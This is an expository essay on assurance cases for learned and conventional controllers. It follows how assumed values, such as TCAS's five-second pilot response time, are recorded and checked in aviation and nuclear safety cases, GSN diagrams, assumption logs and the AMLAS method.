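# Assurance cases for learned controllers and the assumed values they rest on

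## What an assurance case is and where assumed values enter it

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. In Britain and in most of the older literature, it is called a safety case. Companies write one to convince a regulator, but also for their own use. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a guide for British nuclear inspectors, the main purpose of a safety case is to give the operator the information it needs to manage a plant safely over its whole life.

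Nobody can build an assurance case from measurements of the system alone. The argument also depends on at least one assumed parameter, a number about the world, the plant or people that its writers take as given, such as how long a pilot takes to react, how quickly a steel vessel turns brittle, or how much a given dose of radiation raises the risk of cancer.

### Claims, argument and evidence

An assurance case has a claim, evidence and an argument. The claim is a statement that somebody has to show to be true. The evidence consists of facts such as test results, calculations and operating records. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2015) identifies the explicit argument as the new element. Standards and guidelines mostly list the evidence a manufacturer must produce, without stating why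 that evidence is enough.

Take a controller that keeps two aircraft apart. Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and, between 15 and 35 seconds before a predicted collision, tells the pilot to climb or descend. It does not move the controls itself. A miniature case for it could have this top claim: when another aircraft is on a collision course, the two will pass with at least 400 feet of height between them. Four smaller claims would support it:

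- The device detects the other aircraft and tracks its height accurately enough.
- It alerts the crew in time and picks the direction that gives more room.
- The software does what its specification lays down.
- The crew begin the manoeuvre within five seconds and then hold the vertical speed on the display.

Flight trials could support the tracking claim, simulated encounters the timing claim, and code reviews and tests the software claim. The argument is that if all four claims hold, the top claim follows. In a real case, each of the four would divide into further claims, forming a tree many layers deep that engineers often draw in a standard notation.

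The claim about the crew is different because no inspection of the device could confirm it. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) explains that the software compares possible manoeuvres by projecting each one forward from a fixed template. The template assumes that the crew takes five seconds to respond, and that the aircraft then accelerates vertically at 0.25 g to a steady rate such as 1,500 feet a minute.

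Rushby finds little logical difference between an assumption and any other supporting claim, because a claim holds only if everything supporting it is true. In practice, a supporting claim normally has evidence beneath it, while an assumption may have only a sentence in a document. This is why the Office for Nuclear Regulation has its inspectors ask whether the case documents and justifies every relevant assumption.

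Even a good assurance case falls short of proof, because nobody can test every path through a moderately sized program or know everything about the environment in which it will run. Rushby proposes making the upper steps of the argument strictly deductive and confining all doubt to the steps that rest directly on evidence, but calls this proposal radical and leaves open whether it is feasible in practice. It would help anyone worried about assumed values, because loosely worded reasoning higher in the argument could no longer obscure a number with little support.

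### From Windscale to the cockpit

Safety cases grew largely out of British accidents. In 1957 a plutonium-producing reactor at Windscale caught fire. Britain's first Nuclear Installations Act and its nuclear inspectorate followed (Nuclear Engineering International, *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*). Nuclear operators began to write safety cases for their designs, at first as long narratives. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens gave the approach a more general basis by recommending that those who create a risk should control it, and that regulations should set goals and leave the methods open.

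Offshore oil stayed under an older permit system until 6 July 1988, when the Piper Alpha platform exploded and 167 people died. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations, the first of which was a safety case for every installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). According to Rushby, reportable offshore accidents in Britain fell by more than 75% within a decade, though other changes after the disaster may also have contributed to the fall.

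Safety cases began to include an explicit argument when engineers had to account for software. In the late 1970s, Britain was considering an American reactor design that relied on computers for emergency shutdown. The engineers working on its safety case found no good way to fit software into a narrative, so they began to set out why the evidence met the goals.

British defence also adopted safety cases, and one of them failed notoriously. In 2006 a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft with a safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all fourteen people aboard. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the official review, described how the ministry outsourced the work on the safety case in 2004–5 and received a large amount of paper. Meanwhile, fuel could reach pipes at 400 degrees in the bottom of the fuselage, and a history of leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had not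 prompted concern. The nuclear regulator's guide draws on that review when it warns that a complicated case can create false confidence.

In civil aviation, by contrast, a manufacturer wins certification for a new airliner mostly by showing compliance with regulations and recognised standards. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, lists 71 objectives for the most critical programs. Rushby infers that a sound argument must have informed the committee that wrote them, but the committee did not publish it, so the assurance case remains implicit. As of 2015, investigators had traced no serious airliner incident to faulty software, but they had traced some to faulty requirements for what the software should do.

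Collision avoidance systems go through the same process. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how regulators, manufacturers, operators, and pilots' and controllers' unions agree in committee on a performance standard. For these systems, the standard includes the decision logic itself, written as code. Aviation authorities then approve equipment that complies. A manufacturer that implements the standard also adopts whatever the committee assumed about pilots. The rules for machine learning are still unfinished. In September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the European regulator was moving toward requirements for each domain of aviation.

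### Learned controllers and three kinds of number

Engineers wrote the rules of TCAS by hand. A learned controller is a component that chooses control actions and whose behaviour came from training on data or from trial and error, rather than from an engineer's rules. ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, lies in between. Its designers described the encounter as a mathematical decision problem, and a computer, without training on examples, worked backwards from the moment of collision to fill a table with the expected cost of each advisory in each situation. Researchers have since compressed the table into neural networks, and others have tried deep reinforcement learning, in which a network improves by trial and error in simulation. Both methods produce learned controllers.

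The version of ACAS X that regulators accepted uses the table. Few learned controllers are approved for critical roles, so most of the evidence about assumed values comes from conventional systems.

The numbers in a learned controller and its safety case come from three places. The first is training, which supplies the network's weights. A neural network may have millions or billions of these, and training adjusts them until the network does well on its examples. An engineer usually cannot check whether a single weight is right by comparing it with the world. Traditional assurance depends on a near-complete understanding of critical components, which trained networks do not allow. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) identify this as the central difficulty in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. Testing alone cannot make up for this lack of understanding in aviation, where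 the acceptable rate of catastrophic failure is about one in a billion flight hours.

Designers choose the settings, so a setting can be criticised as unwise but not as false. The optimisation behind ACAS X includes a large penalty for a collision and smaller ones for issuing an advisory, strengthening it or reversing it. No experiment could measure the right penalty for a nuisance alert, because the figure expresses a trade-off between safety and pilots' patience. The developers spent 15 months repeatedly adjusting the logic and running simulations. The 400-foot minimum in the miniature case is also a setting.

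An assumed parameter can be false because it describes something outside the design. In ACAS X, these parameters include the random accelerations of the other aircraft and the pilot's delay. The delay follows a geometric distribution, so a pilot who has not yet responded has the same chance of starting in each time step. If that chance were one in five each second, the average delay would be five seconds, and about a fifth of pilots would still not have responded after seven seconds. This is more realistic than a fixed delay, but the probability is still an assumption.

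The three sorts of number do not stay separate. When a computer optimises a table or a network trains in a simulator, the simulated pilots' delay affects the whole result. Engineers cannot find and correct the five-second delay in the finished table or network, so they have to change the model and optimise or train again.

### How one number carries the top claim

Some arithmetic shows how much rests on the delay. Suppose both aircraft fly level at the same height, the other one holds its course, and the alert comes 25 seconds before they would meet. The crew wait *d* seconds, accelerate upward at 0.25 g (*a* = 8 feet per second squared) until they are climbing at 1,500 feet a minute (*v* = 25 feet per second), and hold that rate. By the time the aircraft cross, the crew have gained

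*h* = *v* × (25 − *d* − *v*/2*a*) feet.

A delay of five seconds gives a gain of about 461 feet, which satisfies the claim. Each further second reduces the gain by 25 feet. At eight seconds the gain is 386 feet and the top claim is false, even though every component has worked perfectly. The claim holds only for delays up to about 7.4 seconds.

A proof that the logic always achieves 400 feet in this situation would be valid for pilots who react in five seconds, even if real pilots do not. A million simulated encounters with five-second pilots would also give good results, but if the assumed reaction time is wrong, running ten million would only make the wrong answer more precise. The proof and the simulations both depend on that assumption, so they fail together and are not independent support. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) makes a similar general point that a checked step does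 not establish its premises about the environment or replace an operational assurance argument.

Some results hold even if the assumed values are wrong. Katz and colleagues give the example of checking that a neural network always advises a climb when both aircraft are flying level and the other one is below. That property doesn't depend on how quickly the pilot reacts, but it also doesn't show that the aircraft will reach 400 feet of separation.

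Engineers need evidence that does not take the assumed delay as an input to show that the delay is wrong, so they have to observe real crews. Kuchar and Drumm report data from a radar near Boston that recorded pilots' responses to climb advisories between June 2005 and January 2006. Only 13% of the responses matched the software's assumption. In 63% of cases, the pilots moved in the right direction but less promptly or less vigorously than assumed, and in 24% they moved in the opposite direction.

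These figures do not mean that TCAS failed in 87% of encounters. Some crews probably had the other aircraft in sight and decided they did not need to follow the advisory, and around Boston controllers often let pilots keep their distance by eye. But the figures do undermine any unconditional statement of the benefit. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that collision risk falls roughly 62-fold when both aircraft carry TCAS, which holds only if the crews respond to their advisories. Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, add that the pilot models then in use treated all encounters alike, so simulations could underestimate the risk in some of them.

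On 1 July 2002, a related assumption failed over Überlingen, Germany. A Russian airliner and a cargo jet, both with TCAS, were on a collision course. Air traffic control told the Russian crew to descend, while their TCAS advisory was to climb, and they descended. The cargo crew followed their own advisory and also descended. The aircraft collided, and 71 people died. TCAS can reverse an advisory that is not working, but this safeguard depended on the crew obeying the advisory. The software on the Russian aircraft, which had priority for triggering a reversal, kept projecting the climb that the crew were not flying, and that projection showed adequate separation until the last few seconds.

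Even if the cargo jet had held priority, the logic would still have blocked a reversal, because the designers allowed none while the aircraft were within 100 feet of each other vertically. European researchers proposed dropping that limit. They also proposed that the software check how the aircraft was moving instead of assuming that the pilots had obeyed the advisory. If the motion did not fit the advisory, the software would project the aircraft's path from the measured motion.

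Bloomfield and Rushby consider assumptions about the environment often the most difficult and fault-prone part of engineering a system. When an assumption is a number, it matters who records it, who checks it and against what, and what happens to the assurance case, and to the permission that depends on it, when somebody finds the number wrong. It may also matter where the number came from. The five-second figure describes pilots, who vary. A constant from physics, a cancer risk per unit of radiation or a time constant measured in nerve cells seems more reliable, but whether a scientific origin makes a number safer to use is a separate question from whether the number is right for this system in this use.

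## How aviation and nuclear safety cases record an assumption

Engineers usually discover an assumption when an analysis needs a fact that nobody has yet. Early in an aircraft's design, a team carries out a functional hazard assessment, working out what would happen if each function failed or misbehaved. For collision avoidance, the outcome after an alert sounds depends on how quickly the crew respond. No crew has flown the aircraft and the cockpit may exist only as drawings, so the team might enter five seconds and continue the analysis.

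Other people can't challenge an assumed value while it is only in one engineer's spreadsheet. It has to appear in the safety case's argument, with a note of who will check it and how. If the case needs the value to stay true for thirty years, someone must also be instructed to keep it true.

### The assumption in the diagram

Many engineers draw their arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. The Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, now maintains the definition, most recently in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard (Version 3)* (2021). In a GSN diagram, a rectangle holds a goal, GSN's word for a claim. A parallelogram holds a strategy, which describes how smaller goals add up to a larger one, and a circle holds a solution, which refers to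 an item of evidence. Arrows that mean "supported by" lead from the top goal down to the evidence.

Other elements sit beside the goals and strategies:

- A context element gives information that the reader needs in order to interpret a claim, such as a definition or the range of speeds it covers.
- A justification element gives the writers' reason for a choice, for example why they split a goal in one way and not another.
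- An assumption element, an oval marked with an A, holds a statement that the writers take as true.

Astah's *Model Elements in GSN*, a guide from a maker of diagram software, defines an assumption as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement". The drawing rules also prevent a diagram from supporting an assumption directly. "Supported by" arrows connect only goals, strategies and solutions. An assumption attaches with an "in context of" arrow, and nothing can be attached beneath it. To find out whether the assumption is true, a reader has to look outside the diagram or find a separate goal that deals with it.

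Here is the collision-avoidance example from the previous section as a GSN fragment:

- Goal G1: the two aircraft pass with at least 400 feet of height between them.
- Context C1, attached to G1: both aircraft are level at the same height, the other one holds its course, and the alert comes 25 seconds before they would meet.
- Strategy S1, under G1: calculate the height gained between the crew's response and the crossing.
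- Assumption A1, attached to S1: the crew respond within five seconds.
- Justification J1, attached to S1: the collision-avoidance software uses the same response time.
- Goal G2, under S1: the calculated gain is at least 400 feet.
- Solution Sn1, under G2: the calculation, with a result of 461 feet.

J1 is true, but the software's use of five seconds is not evidence that pilots take five seconds. A reviewer could follow the whole argument and repeat the arithmetic without finding anything wrong.

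The main alternative to GSN is the claims-arguments-evidence style, which grew out of work by Robin Bloomfield, Peter Bishop and colleagues at the London consultancy Adelard. In its stricter forms, each step of the argument has a side-claim, a statement of what must be true for the step to be valid. In the example, the side-claim for the step from "the calculated gain is 461 feet" to "the aircraft will pass with at least 400 feet between them" would be that the calculation describes real encounters, including how real crews respond.

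Like any claim, a side-claim needs evidence or further claims beneath it. The obvious evidence is a record of what crews do, such as the Boston radar recordings. The side-claim fails on that evidence, at least for the traffic around Boston. The team would have to assume a slower response, issue the alert earlier or limit the top claim to crews who respond in time.

Both notations allow an assumed value to be supported or left without evidence. A GSN user can draw the response time as a goal and put evidence under it, and someone using side-claims can leave one unsupported. In practice, the choice of notation mainly affects whether a reviewer notices the gap, because reviewers don't expect evidence under the oval that marks an assumption in GSN, while a claim with nothing beneath it looks unfinished.

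Some statements can stay unsupported, because a case that argued for everything would never end. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) says that an assertion without evidence should be self-evidently true to practitioners in the field. Practitioners would accept that an aircraft loses height when it descends, but if a case assumed that a pilot responds within five seconds, they would ask which crew, in which cockpit and after what warning. The guidance also says that every assumption should be traceable to its source through explicit references to controlled versions of documents. Then, if a committee revises its pilot model, somebody can find the cases that used the old one.

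### An open entry and a closed one

Aircraft makers keep a more detailed record of assumptions outside the diagram. The main industry guideline for developing aircraft systems is ARP4754B, SAE International's *Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023). It covers the whole aircraft and its systems, with individual pieces of software covered by DO-178C.

*How to Manage Assumptions in Aircraft System Development* (Balashova, 2023) explains the procedure under the previous edition, ARP4754A, which defines assumptions as statements, principles or premises "offered without proof". Some concern operations or the environment, such as how long equipment runs on the ground for each hour of flight. Others concern the design, including crew response times and failure rates. Installation assumptions include, for example, that two independent power supplies feed the standby instrument.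 For servicing, engineers usually assume that repairs do not make the aircraft less safe.

Balashova recommends a table with one row for each assumption. The entry for the crew's response might begin like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | CAS_SFHA_A_01 (first assumption in the collision-avoidance hazard assessment) |
| Assumption | The crew begin the manoeuvre within five seconds of the advisory |
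| Failure condition affected | Less than 400 feet of separation after a correct advisory |
| Validation method | Simulator tests with airline crews; analysis of recorded responses |
| Status | Open |
| Records | None yet |

An independent reviewer then has to challenge the entry. ARP4754A requires engineers to validate assumptions as rigorously as requirements, by review, analysis or test. The entry's status changes to "in progress" and, once the evidence is on file, to "closed". Preliminary safety assessments can contain open assumptions, but final ones cannot. An entry can also be removed when the information it stood in for becomes available, for example when the designers publish the wiring layout that the safety engineers had been guessing at.

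This is a much better record than an oval with a sentence in it. Its weakness is that an assumption can be marked "closed" after a review in which an expert reads a standard and agrees that the number looks right, or after a test that measures fifty crews. Only the records column shows the difference, so anyone who relies on the number needs to open the file.

Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained* reports that the new edition keeps the core principles. The standard now leaves more freedom in choosing a validation method, but puts more weight on engineering review and on two-way links between a requirement and its evidence. It also requires a documented analysis of every modification, which classifies each element of the aircraft as new, modified, affected, or unmodified and unaffected. The "affected" category is useful for assumed values. If a new display makes the advisory harder to notice,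 the collision-avoidance software's five-second assumption may no longer hold, even though the software hasn't changed.

Jama Software sells tools for this kind of tracking, so it has an interest in describing the task as difficult, but its account of how records go wrong is plausible. Engineers change a component, nobody updates the hazard assessment, and the recorded failures gradually stop matching the aircraft being built.

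Regulators have been slow to adopt the new edition formally. *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2011), in which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognises ARP4754A, is still active, although Jama Software found 2026 FAA documents stating that it covers the required aspects of the B edition. In Europe, EASA's *Development Assurance Considerations in Product Certification* (2024) gives guidance based on the European equivalent of ARP4754B. These practices developed around conventional systems, and standards for machine learning add further records.

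### What the FAA accepts in place of proof

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B, 2024) describes one acceptable way to show that an airliner's systems are safe enough. Applicants can propose another, but those who follow the circular must identify and justify their assumptions and summarise the justification in the safety analysis. They can validate an assumption from experience with similar systems if they allow for differences in design, use and environment.

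When no such experience exists and the case depends on the assumption, the applicant can either add conservatism to the analysis or the design, or show that the conclusion does not change over the range in which the true value could lie.

Both are easy to apply to the crew's response time. In the worked example, the aircraft still had 400 feet of separation with any delay up to about 7.4 seconds. If the team could show that crews always respond within seven seconds, the exact figure would not matter. Otherwise, it might use a bounding value, one chosen to be worse than any it expects. With a delay of ten seconds, the separation falls to about 336 feet, so the claim fails. To recover the 400 feet, the alert would have to come about 27.6 seconds before the crossing instead of 25. Alerting earlier produces more unnecessary alerts, and crews who get used to false alarms may respond more slowly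 to real ones.

The circular also allows a manufacturer to relax a cautious value using data it collects after the aircraft enters service, for example by lengthening the interval between checks.

Some assumptions need no evidence because they are deliberately pessimistic. Applicants must assume that any single component can fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and show that the result would not be catastrophic. They normally assign a probability of 1 to conditions the aircraft is designed for, such as landing in very low visibility. For other conditions, the FAA publishes probabilities, based on research by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre, that applicants can use without further justification. An applicant who wants to use a different figure must provide statistically valid data or service experience.

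The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability that a flight crew will make a mistake. Instead, the applicant verifies that the warning appears, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to complete the required action in time. Engineers, pilots and human-factors specialists make these judgements, using simulator or flight tests in complicated situations. If the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the analysis can assume that the crew completes the action successfully, even though in practice they might not.

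This relies heavily on the specialists' judgement, so the record of how they reached it matters. The current edition places more emphasis on documenting pilots' response times because Congress demanded it in 2020 after the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents. European guidance is similar. As Balashova describes it, applicants should document expected crew behaviour as an assumption, link it to evidence and check it more rigorously when they are less confident in it.

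Even the best-known number in aviation safety, the limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, has assumptions behind it. The FAA traces it to British work on Concorde in the 1960s. The British authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused 10% of them. That gave a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system failures together. Adding up every possible failure proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and divided the target equally:

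10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

An aircraft with three hundred such failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, would reach three times the original target, even though its analysis would show each one meeting the limit.

### From an assumption to somebody's duty

Many assumptions in the file are about what people will do. When a case relies on a crew action, the procedure should appear in the flight manual, and the FAA expects the manufacturer to have a way of making sure that no such procedure is missing. Pilots then train on the procedure, but they may never be told that the case assumed they would respond within a certain time.

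For maintenance, the assumed number turns directly into a schedule. Imagine a backup valve that can fail without anyone noticing, because the aircraft uses it only when the main valve fails. Let *λ* be its failure rate per flight hour and *T* the time between checks. One way to satisfy the FAA is to keep the chance that the valve has already failed to one in a thousand:

*λT* ≤ 1/1000.

Suppose the main valve fails once in a million hours, and the manufacturer assumes that the backup valve fails at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Mechanics then have to check the backup at least every 500 flight hours, which keeps the probability that it has already failed to about 10⁻³ or less. The two valves together then fail at a rate of at most about 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is just acceptable.

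If the backup's real failure rate is ten times higher than assumed, and the inspection interval is still 500 hours, the chance that the backup has already failed is about one in a hundred. The combined rate is then 10⁻⁸, ten times too high, even though the mechanics have done everything asked of them. They would find dead valves more often than the analysis predicts, which could reveal the error, but only if somebody collects the results and compares them with the assumed rate.

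A check like this can become a certification maintenance requirement, which goes into the mandatory limitations section of the maintenance instructions. The FAA prefers that manufacturers avoid needing one. It considers periodic checks for hidden failures undesirable where a reliable automatic monitor would be practical, because a monitor shortens the time a failure can stay hidden.

Suppliers get their duties through specifications. One of Balashova's examples is an assumption that the main flight display shows wrong information less than once in ten million flight hours. If another company makes the display, the aircraft manufacturer has to put that figure in the specification, and the supplier has to show that the display meets it. The supplier may in turn assume two independent power supplies, which the aircraft manufacturer must provide. Once a company has accepted an obligation and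 shown that it has met it, the figure is no longer an assumption in any important sense.

This works well for displays, valves and check intervals. It works only partly for pilots, because a manual and training can influence but not determine how quickly they respond. It does not work at all for the weather or a property of steel, so a case that depends on one of those still needs evidence that the assumed value is right.

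### A tank of water in a nuclear safety case

Nuclear operators similarly turn values assumed in the safety analysis into operating limits. Suppose the analysis of a broken cooling pipe assumes that emergency pumps can draw on 1,500 cubic metres of water. The tank normally holds more, so 1,500 is a bounding value. The level gauge may read up to 30 cubic metres too high, so the operating limit is a reading of at least 1,530. Staff check the level at set intervals. If the reading falls below the limit, they must refill the tank within a fixed time or shut the reactor down.

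In Britain, a nuclear site licence requires the operator's safety case to identify the limits and conditions necessary for safety. These are known in the licence as operating rules, and the operator must follow them.

The inspectors who assess the case use the Office for Nuclear Regulation's Safety Assessment Principles, expectations last revised in 2020. One group of principles covers the validity of data and models. Models should adequately represent the plant and its physical processes. The operator should show, by reference to established physical data, experiments or other suitable means, that data are valid for the circumstances in which the analysis uses them. For example, accurate measurements of fresh steel would not be enough to establish the properties of a vessel after forty years of radiation.

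The same group of principles calls for sensitivity studies to find out how far the conclusions depend on the assumptions, data and methods. Under these principles, operators should also collect data throughout the plant's life, and review and update the analysis. This continued review is a useful addition to the aviation table, where the final status is "closed". A nuclear plant may run for sixty years, and an assumption that was correct when the operator filed it can become false in that time without anyone making a mistake.

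American operators describe the plant and its accident analyses in a safety analysis report. Under a federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.36, they derive technical specifications from those analyses, and the specifications become part of the operating licence. One reason to include a quantity is that it is a starting condition for an accident analysis involving one of the barriers that contain radioactive material. The water in the tank could qualify. The assumed 1,500 cubic metres would then be a legal limit for control room staff, and the specifications would also set the schedule for checking it and the action to take if it is not met.

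Operators can only obey limits on things they control, so the specifications restrict a reactor's pressure and temperature rather than the rate at which its vessel turns brittle. Someone other than the operators has to keep checking that the assumed rate is still right.

### Who can change the number

Another American rule, 10 CFR 50.59, determines when a licensed operator can make changes without first asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A change that requires new technical specifications, such as lowering the tank's limit from 1,530 to 1,450 cubic metres, always needs a licence amendment.

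For other changes, the operator applies eight criteria and needs approval if the change meets any of them. Four cover more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident, in the likelihood that safety equipment malfunctions, or in the consequences of either. Two cover new kinds of accident and malfunctions with a different result from those in the safety analysis report. The last two cover changes that would exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers and departures from the report's method of evaluation.

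The last criterion matters for assumed values because a safety margin depends on the calculation method as well as the number put into it. Suppose engineers replace an old, cautious computer model of the pipe break with a more realistic one, and the reactor now appears to stay cooler. The tank and the assumed volume of water are unchanged, but the calculated margin has grown, and the operator could use the increase to justify other changes. The operator generally needs NRC approval before adopting a method that gives more favourable results, unless the NRC has already approved it for that purpose.

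As part of a 553-page revision of its licensing rules (Power Magazine, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*), the NRC proposed in July 2026 to loosen 50.59. According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026), operators could use quantitative risk calculations to show that an increase is no more than minimal. They could also change methods that previously needed NRC review, if they had adopted an acceptable programme for verifying and validating their models and dealing with uncertainty.

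The NRC argues that this would let operators evaluate advanced models through a structured process instead of fixed requirements. The case for this is reasonable, since a modern model may describe the accident better than one from the 1970s, and a long approval process discourages operators from using it. But the check would apply to the programme that produced a method instead of the method itself, so the quality of the operator's records would matter more. Quantitative risk results also depend on assumed failure rates and assumptions about human error. If operators use those results to show that a change is minor, an error in one rate could affect many decisions that nobody outside the company reviews in advance.

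NRC chairman Ho Nieh said the wider package removes "unnecessary conservatism", and the agency estimated savings of up to $1.86 billion for itself and the industry. Some bounding values are probably more cautious than necessary. To judge whether 1,500 cubic metres is one of them, an engineer has to know why a predecessor chose it. If the file contains only the number, the engineer cannot tell whether its margin covers a real uncertainty or was added out of habit.

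### Too much paper, too little understanding

Recording assumptions more fully makes a safety case longer, and many people in the field think the cases are already too long. In Britain, a taskforce commissioned by the prime minister published its Nuclear Regulatory Review in November 2025. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's summary in Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026), the review's central finding was that regulation required more procedure than the dangers justified. Safety cases had become longer and more complicated, and regulators sometimes duplicated each other's work. The government accepted all 47 of the review's recommendations in March 2026.

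Several of the reforms concern how the regulators are organised. The taskforce recommended a single commission in the long term. Until Parliament creates it, the Office for Nuclear Regulation acts as lead regulator among six bodies. British regulators are also assessing reactor designs with their American and Canadian counterparts. This could save an operator from making the same argument several times, but it would not by itself make any one version easier to understand.

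In 2007, two York researchers, Ibrahim Habli and Tim Kelly, warned that a Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) diagram is only a picture of a safety case, just as Magritte's painting of a pipe is only a picture of a pipe. In his 2009 review of the Nimrod accident, Haddon-Cave criticised consultants for producing GSN charts that could be yards long and had become an end in themselves. He also pointed out that a chart whose top goal is "the aircraft is acceptably safe" starts from the conclusion, and so encourages its writers to look for support instead of problems.

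Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, takes the complaint further, citing the Nuclear Regulatory Review to argue that safety cases risk losing, or have already lost, their connection with the understanding people need to make responsible decisions. The British nuclear principles expect an operator to show that it understands its hazards and how to control them, but a company can produce complete and consistent documents without anyone there having that understanding. People also tend to overestimate how well they understand a complicated system until they have to explain it step by step.

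Automation could make this worse. Bloomfield has worked on software that assembles assurance cases from reusable theories about a type of system. The software might reduce errors and let reviewers concentrate on whether the theories are right. But a theory may be as hard to check as the case it replaces, and language models can generate plausible arguments with errors that reviewers struggle to find. Reviewers who receive a finished argument may also miss problems they would have noticed while arguing about it with colleagues.

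Part of Bloomfield's answer applies directly to assumed values. The philosopher Catherine Elgin argues that understanding often depends on statements that are not literally true but are true enough for a purpose. Engineers use such statements all the time. The designers of the collision-avoidance software assumed that pilots wait five seconds and then accelerate at 0.25 g, but they did not need to believe that many pilots do exactly that. On this view, the record should explain what the simplification is for and how wrong it can be before the conclusion changes, because a later reader can't learn either from "five seconds" marked as validated.

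Bloomfield proposes two documents. An Understanding Basis would set out why the people involved understand enough for a particular decision. It would use the structure of Assurance 2.0, a stricter form of claims-arguments-evidence that Bloomfield developed with Rushby. In a Personal Understanding Statement, one person would explain what they understand about the system, the evidence and the remaining doubts, so that others could challenge their understanding. An official approving the collision-avoidance case might have to explain where the five seconds came from and why the claim fails at eight.

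Reviewers would also face deliberate obstacles. They might be given a convincing but faulty argument to see whether they notice, asked to retell a formal argument as a plain story, or made to defend the case without automated tools. These exercises seem likely to reveal more than another signature on a form, because a person cannot pass them just by having the right documents. But Bloomfield describes the work as preliminary and has not yet run trials, so nobody knows how much time the exercises would take or whether they would help reviewers catch a wrong number. The two new documents could also add to the paperwork that the taskforce complained about.

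## What the record must add when the controller is learned

In a conventional aircraft program, an engineer can trace each requirement to the code that implements it. The rule that stopped TCAS from reversing an advisory within 100 feet, for instance, would take only a few lines. A reviewer could find them, ask why the limit was 100 feet, and change it without touching the rest of the code. Engineers can also trace code back to requirements. A line that implements no requirement is suspicious because it may do something nobody wanted.

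A learned controller has no such lines. The program that runs a neural network mostly multiplies and adds, and it would look the same whether the network was well trained or dangerous. The two networks would differ in their weights, and no single weight corresponds to a rule about reversals.

Certification also relies on measuring how much of a program's code the tests exercise. If tests written from the requirements never reach some of the code, either a requirement is missing or the code should not be there. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by three aircraft industry engineers, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains that this measure is useless for a neural network because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can score 100%.

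By 2021 the European regulator, EASA, had concluded that assurance should shift towards the data and the learning process, a new activity it calls learning assurance. In a paper quoted by Aviation Today (2021), EASA said the main challenge was to guarantee that a system trained on a sample will perform adequately on the data it receives in operation.

A safety case that makes this shift takes on at least four assumptions that a conventional one can often avoid. For a learned collision-avoidance controller, the log might gain these rows:

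| Assumption | What it means here | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| The training data represent operation | Training encounters resemble real ones, including how crews respond | Crews near a busy airport often keep their distance by eye |
| Performance carries over to unseen cases | The network also chooses well in encounters that it did not train on | A slightly different closing speed turns "climb" into "descend" |
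| The operational design domain is complete, and something detects when the aircraft leaves it | The stated operating conditions include everything that matters | A third aircraft arrives, and the conditions mention only two |
| The simulator resembles the plant | Simulated aircraft move as real ones do | A heavy aircraft at high altitude climbs more slowly than the simulated one |

A good test score supports the statement in the second row only if the statement in the first row is true. Developers usually set aside part of their data for testing, so the test cases come from the same source as the training cases and share its errors, including any wrong assumption about pilots.

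The old entry for the crew's response time also has to change. In a conventional case, it can point to a calculation. For a learned controller, it has to point to the version of the simulator or dataset that contains the five-second value, and link that version to every network trained on it.

### AMLAS and the stop sign

The best-known method for building a safety case around a learned component is AMLAS, which researchers at the University of York published as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). Each of its six stages has a GSN argument template that developers fill in. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (2025), Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues apply all six stages to a self-driving car's stop-sign detector. The detector only reports signs, and another component decides when to brake.

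**Scoping** sets out what the component must do for the vehicle to be safe, before anyone chooses a learning method. The detector must find a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of video frames once the sign is within 80 metres. False detections must occur in fewer than 1% of frames, and the detector must place real signs to within 1.2 metres. The argument is that a component meeting these requirements is safe in the system and environment described. The evidence is the vehicle's hazard analysis, and an oval in the diagram records the assumption that this analysis found the right requirements.

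The 80-metre figure depends on the car's assumed top speed and its braking on a bad road. A car that slows by 3.5 metres per second every second can stop within 80 metres from about 53 miles an hour. If a slippery road cuts that deceleration to 2, the limit is about 40 miles an hour, before allowing for any delay in the computer. The 95% figure depends on the car having many frames in which to see each sign. If misses were independent, five in a row would happen about three times in ten million. But a branch that hides the sign in one frame will probably hide it in the next, so a team that relied on independence would have to record that assumption too.

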